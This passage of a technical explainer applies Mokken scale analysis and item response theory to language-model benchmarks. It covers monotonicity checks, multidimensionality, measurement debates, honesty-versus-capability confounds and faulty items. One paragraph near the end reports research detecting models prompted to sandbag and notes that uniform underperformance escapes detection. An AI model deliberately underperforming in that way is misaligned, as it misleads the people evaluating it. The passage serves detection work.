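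Every item has an overall pass rate of 55%, so the largest possible covariance of two items is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Two law items have a covariance of 0.1225, which gives an H of 0.49. The two abilities correlate at 0.8, so a law item and a chemistry item have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.1225 = 0.098 and an H of 0.40. The overall H is 0.44, a medium scale by Mokken's labels. Automated item selection at the usual bound of 0.3 would put all ten items in one scale.

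The earlier benchmark of algebra and programming items failed the monotonicity check, but this one passes. The pass rates on any item, by the number of correct answers on the other nine, are:

| Rest score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 42% | 50% | 64% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

The benchmark also passes the manifest test of item ordering, because any two items are equally hard at every rest score. H^T would be close to zero, as it is for any set of equally hard items.

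These values are exact for an unlimited pool of language models, so adding more models would not make the benchmark fail. But models with the same middling score can have different strengths. About 73% of the models with five correct answers out of ten are good at exactly one of the two subjects. Half of these would be a poor choice for legal work and the other half for chemistry.

Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, prove that this problem is general. When a benchmark measures several independent traits, and the probability of answering each item correctly depends on only one trait and rises with it, then under mild conditions no two items correlate negatively and every item has manifest monotonicity. If the traits depend on a common higher-order trait, the items still never correlate negatively, and H can exceed 0.3.

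Conditional association can detect the second trait in the example. Among language models with four correct answers on the other eight items, a law item and a chemistry item correlate at −0.18, which is impossible under monotone homogeneity. Detecting this correlation four times out of five would take about 190 models with that rest score. Only 6% of the pool has it, so the whole pool would need about 3,000 models. Combining all 25 law-chemistry pairs would reduce the number needed.

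Ellis and Sijtsma developed CARP (conditioning on added regression predictions), a more sensitive version of this check. For each pair of items, the analyst predicts both answers from all the other items by linear regression, using separate training data to estimate the weights. The analyst then adds the two predictions, groups respondents with similar sums, and computes the covariance of the two items within each group. If the items depend on different traits, respondents who are higher on one trait than others in their group are usually lower on the other trait, because their sums are similar, so the covariance tends to be negative.

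In simulations, CARP was more powerful than the ordinary rest score in large samples if one trait was more important than the other or if there was a third trait. In small samples with two equally important traits, the ordinary rest score did better. Most model pools are small, so it makes sense to try both. *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT* (Ellis, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2025) combines the results for all item pairs into a single test of monotone homogeneity.

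### A single latent variable always exists

A single latent variable could still explain all the answers to the law and chemistry benchmark, but the same is true of any response matrix, so this does not defend the benchmark. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that two-valued variables are independent given some latent variable if and only if they have a joint distribution. The answers in any response matrix have a joint distribution because every language model answered all the items. The proof uses the construction from the first section, which gives each possible row of answers its own value of the latent variable.

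A joint distribution can fail to exist only if the results don't all come from the same respondents. Suppose three items each have a pass rate of 50%, and every pair correlates at −0.5. Suppes and Zanotti show that the three correlations must add up to at least −1. These add up to −1.5, so no single group of respondents could produce them on all three items. Such numbers could arise only if each correlation came from a different group.

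The latent variable for the benchmark of law and chemistry items is simpler than the one in the proof. It has four values, one for each combination of abilities.

| Value | Good at | Pass a law item | Pass a chemistry item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | Chemistry only | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | Law only | 90% | 20% |
| 4 | Both | 90% | 90% |

This is one variable, and the answers are independent once its value is fixed. But the curve for chemistry items falls as the variable goes from 2 to 3, and swapping these two values would make the law curve fall instead. Without monotonicity, the claim that a benchmark measures "one thing" therefore excludes no possible data. Suppes and Zanotti say that their variable's artificiality severely limits its scientific interest.

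### Does a pass show that the trait is a quantity?

As the first section explained, the Mokken assumptions allow one to order language models but not to measure the distances between them. Junker (1990), in *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*, cites a result by William Stout that even with unlimited items, the trait is unique only up to an increasing transformation. Adding items therefore makes the order more certain but does not provide a unit for measuring distances.

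Averages of trait levels are as arbitrary as distances between them. Suppose one developer has two language models at trait levels 1 and 5, and another has two at levels 2 and 3. The first developer's average is higher, 3 against 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the averages are 0.80 and 0.90, so the second developer is ahead. Both scales put the four models in the same order, and nothing in the response matrix favours either scale. Claims that progress is speeding up or that one lead is twice another have the same problem when they refer to ability.

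If one language model solves 400 items and another solves 350, the difference is 50 items, and it is legitimate to average such counts. But the result describes only these particular items. Adding 100 easy items that both models solve would leave the difference at 50 but reduce it as a percentage.

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that psychologists should first ask whether an attribute can be measured, and that they routinely fail to do so. In his view, to measure something is to find the ratio between an amount of it and a unit. This requires the attribute to have an additive structure, as length does, and whether mathematical ability has one is an empirical question. Michell accused psychometricians of assuming that it does and building statistical methods on that assumption.

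Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that latent variable models do test the assumption that an attribute is quantitative. The Rasch model, for example, implies that the log-odds of success equal a respondent's ability minus an item's difficulty, up to a common slope. Data can contradict this, although a poor fit does not show which part of the model is wrong. Michell answered that the apparent quantity comes from the shape of the error distribution. As answers become less noisy, the Rasch curves steepen into the steps of a Guttman scale, which contains only an order. Removing error from the data would then also remove the evidence that the attribute is quantitative, which would be odd.

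Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that the Rasch model's additivity is testable. However, the test concerns pass probabilities, and its result applies to ability only if one chooses the log-odds scale. If ability is expressed as e^θ instead of θ, the formula becomes a ratio but its predictions stay the same. The dispute hardly arises for monotone homogeneity, which does not assume additivity.

Michell's objection therefore does not undermine ordinal uses of a score. Sijtsma and colleagues, including Borsboom, defend such a use and argue that item response theory justifies it mathematically. An order is enough to rank language models on a leaderboard. Passing the Mokken checks does not support a forecast that extrapolates ability over time, because such a forecast requires more than an order.

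### Could an honesty scale be a capability scale?

A pass also does not show which trait the items all measure. If stronger language models know more facts and understand questions better, items meant to measure truthfulness may instead rank the models by general capability.

The suspicion is reasonable because capability is a large source of variation. Hardy and colleagues found in *AI Cartography* that about 40% of the variance in Open LLM Leaderboard scores was linked to model size. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues reported that TruthfulQA scores closely track general capability. In 2025 a team led by Ren presented MASK, a benchmark that compares what a language model says under pressure with what it says when it has no incentive to lie. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. Truthfulness scores may therefore largely reflect capability,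 though a score that directly compares a model's statements with its beliefs apparently need not.

In the safety data described earlier, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three broad dimensions: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77% of the variation between language models. Truthfulness formed its own dimension, so it is not just another form of refusal. These data cannot show whether it also differs from capability, because all eight benchmarks were about safety. The researchers named the dimensions by looking at which benchmarks went together, and they say the names need more validation.

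A direct test would group language models by their score on an unrelated capability benchmark and compute H for the honesty items within each group. If capability alone explains the shared order, H should fall to about zero. For example, the two equally hard items had an H of 0.25 in the earlier pool of weak and strong models, but would have an H of zero among the strong models alone. A clearly positive H within groups would be evidence of some other cause, which could be honesty, a shared question format or grader, or differences in capability that the grouping missed.

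### When H is low

A low but positive H is consistent with monotone homogeneity. H may be low because the models tested span a narrow range of ability, the items are noisy or easy to guess, or the benchmark mixes several traits.

Adding language models with more varied ability shows whether H is low because the original models were too similar in ability. The earlier comparison of single answers with majority results shows how much noise lowers H. For multiple-choice items, an open-answer version shows how much guessing lowers it.

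Comparing H within and between subjects can help distinguish items that measure one trait weakly from items that measure several traits. Suppose H is 0.15 for a benchmark of law and chemistry items. If the items all measure one trait weakly, H should be about 0.15 both within each subject and between subjects. If they measure two traits, H might be 0.28 within subjects and 0.02 between them. The analyst must choose the subjects before looking at the data, because almost any set of items can be divided afterwards into groups that correlate better internally.

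The ranking can survive a low H if the benchmark is long. Take items that are equally difficult and all correlate at 0.10, so that H is also 0.10. The reliability of the score, meaning the share of its variance that is not due to chance, is

reliability = J × 0.10 / (1 + (J − 1) × 0.10)

where J is the number of items. With 10 items it is 0.53, and with 500 items it is 0.98. Mokken developed his thresholds for short scales, where each item matters much more. An analyst who wants to know whether a ranking on a 500-item benchmark is repeatable should therefore look at reliability rather than at H.

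High reliability does not show that the items have one trait in common. Sijtsma and colleagues point out that classical test theory, where the concept of reliability comes from, allows every item to measure something different. The ten law and chemistry items, for example, have a reliability of at least 0.89 by the same formula, with their average correlation of 0.44 in place of 0.10.

An item whose coefficient is clearly below zero contradicts monotone homogeneity, and the analyst should treat it like an item with a falling curve.

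### When one item is not monotone

A single faulty item can break the guarantee behind the ranking. Suppose the third item in the first example has a wrong answer key, so that 20% of weak models and only 10% of strong ones pass it. The share of strong models at scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is then 18%, 36%, 62% and 47%, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of ability than a score of 2.

On a long benchmark, the damage is usually small. Junker describes Stout's essential unidimensionality, which allows some individual curves to fall and some items to be slightly dependent. As long as the average curve clearly rises, the proportion of correct answers still recovers the order of respondents as the number of items grows. The exception is a benchmark that the best language models have almost solved. If two models both pass all 950 sound items, their ranking depends entirely on the remaining 50 faulty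 ones.

The raw answers can help explain why a curve falls. If the strongest language models all give the same answer and the key lists another, the key is probably wrong, as with the stapling problem in GSM8K. If only middling models choose a particular wrong option and the strongest answer correctly, the item may be sound but contain an attractive distractor. If the drop disappears when one model family is left out, that family may be specialized, or the grader may misread its output format.

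The order of the language models may also be wrong, especially when there are few of them and their scores are close. The analyst can order them by another benchmark on the same subject and see whether the item still fails. To rule out chance, the analyst should repeat the check on held-out families, preferably with the test by Tijmstra and colleagues, which examines the whole curve at once.

If the answer key is wrong, the analyst can correct it and keep the item. Otherwise, the analyst can publish the ranking with and without the item. Language models whose positions change between the two rankings are too close for the benchmark to separate.

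### When many items are not monotone

When a test flags many items, isolated faults are a less likely cause. The benchmark may measure several traits, something may have disturbed the order of the language models, or the test may be too strict for the data. The last explanation matters for BSDProbe's high flag rates, because BSDProbe compares individual language models rather than averages over many.

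If several traits are responsible, the pass rates should rise again when the rest score includes only items from the same subject. On the algebra and programming benchmark, the pass rate on an algebra item never falls as the number of correct answers on the other algebra items rises. Decreases caused by wrong answer keys would remain after this change, and the strongest models would agree on answers that the key rejects.

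A disturbed order of the models usually has a common source. The grader may be unable to read one model family's answers on half of the benchmark, which puts strong models in low-scoring groups. Removing that family should then clear many flags at once. If the models in the pool are nearly equal, much of their order is due to chance, and adding weaker and stronger models should reduce the number of flags.

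Part of the stochastic ordering result still holds when there are several traits. Ünlü extended it to traits that are only partly ordered, as when one language model is better at algebra and another at programming. A model that is at least as good as another on every trait still tends to get a higher score. But a higher score no longer guarantees that a model is better on any particular trait. With four algebra and five programming items, about 65% of the models with four correct answers are good at algebra, compared with about 35% of those with five.

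Ünlü reports that in simulations such reversals occurred only with extreme and unrealistic parameter values. The algebra and programming items are indeed unusually sharp, since they separate models with pass rates of 90% and 10%. With more typical items, the total score might still give a roughly correct order on each trait, but one would have to check this.

The safest course is to publish a score for each subject and rank the language models separately on each. If one model leads in every subject, it is reasonable to call it better overall. Otherwise, the overall order depends on how many items each subject contributes, which is a decision by the benchmark's designers rather than a fact about the models.

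The total score may still be useful for prediction. Sijtsma and colleagues argue that a score's value ultimately depends on how well it predicts events and behaviour that matter in practice, and that a score can do this without measuring a single trait. A benchmark that mixes law and chemistry could predict success at a job that needs both in about the same proportion. Showing this would require data on job performance, because Mokken's checks do not test how well a score predicts it.

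### When items cross

A failed item ordering does not affect the ranking of language models. In the first example, strong models pass the second item with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.5. If we swap these two probabilities, the second item is easier for weak models (0.5 against 0.2) and the third is easier for strong models (0.8 against 0.5), so the curves cross. But the strong models still have the same three probabilities, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so every number in the table of scores stays the same.

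If the official difficulty levels of a benchmark cross, we can no longer interpret a score as a description of which items a language model can solve. A model that passes level 4 may still fail many items at level 3.

Crossing item response curves also make unusual answers harder to interpret. When the item ordering is invariant, a language model that fails easy items and passes hard ones is suspicious, because it may have memorized some answers or be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). If the curves cross, a strong model that has done neither can show the same pattern.

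The two-parameter model allows for crossings, so it can be a better baseline for judging which response patterns are unusual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to look for language models they had prompted to sandbag. With a false-positive rate of 10%, they detected 90% of the runs in which a language model underperformed only on certain kinds of items. Models that underperformed uniformly were much harder to detect because they looked like ordinary models of lower ability. Such a model could fit a Mokken scale perfectly even though its low score understated its ability.

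One can separate the causes of a crossing in much the same way as those of a falling curve. If two items differ only by chance, the reversal should not reappear when one set of model families is used to order the items and another to test that order. Unequal slopes should produce a reversal at about the same ability in every family. Specialized training should produce one in some families but not in others with the same overall score. If the benchmark measures several traits, reversals should occur mainly between items on different subjects. If one of the two items has a wrong answer key, that item will probably fail the monotonicity check as well. A narrow pool is more likely to hide a crossing than to cause one.

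The table below summarizes these inferences. "Ranking" means the order of language models by number of correct answers. Small differences in score remain uncertain in every row.

| Result | Possible causes | Follow-up | Uses of the score that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks passed | One trait; several traits that usually agree; general capability under another name | CARP; H within groups of equal capability | Ranking, on the assumption of one trait; no claims about distances |
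| Low but positive H | Narrow pool; noisy or guessable items; several traits | Wider pool; repeated answers; H within and between subjects | Ranking, if one trait remains plausible and reliability is high |
| One non-monotone item | Wrong key; attractive wrong option; specialized models; misordered pool; chance | Raw answers; order from another benchmark; held-out families | Ranking, after correcting or removing the item; caution near a perfect score |
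| Many non-monotone items | Several traits; many wrong keys; misordered or narrow pool; overly strict test | Rest scores within subjects; leaving out one family at a time; wider pool | Rankings by subject; prediction, if outside evidence supports it |
| Crossing items | Unequal slopes; specialized models; several traits; wrong key; chance | Order fixed on other families; comparisons between families and subjects | Ranking, if monotone homogeneity holds; no common order of difficulty |
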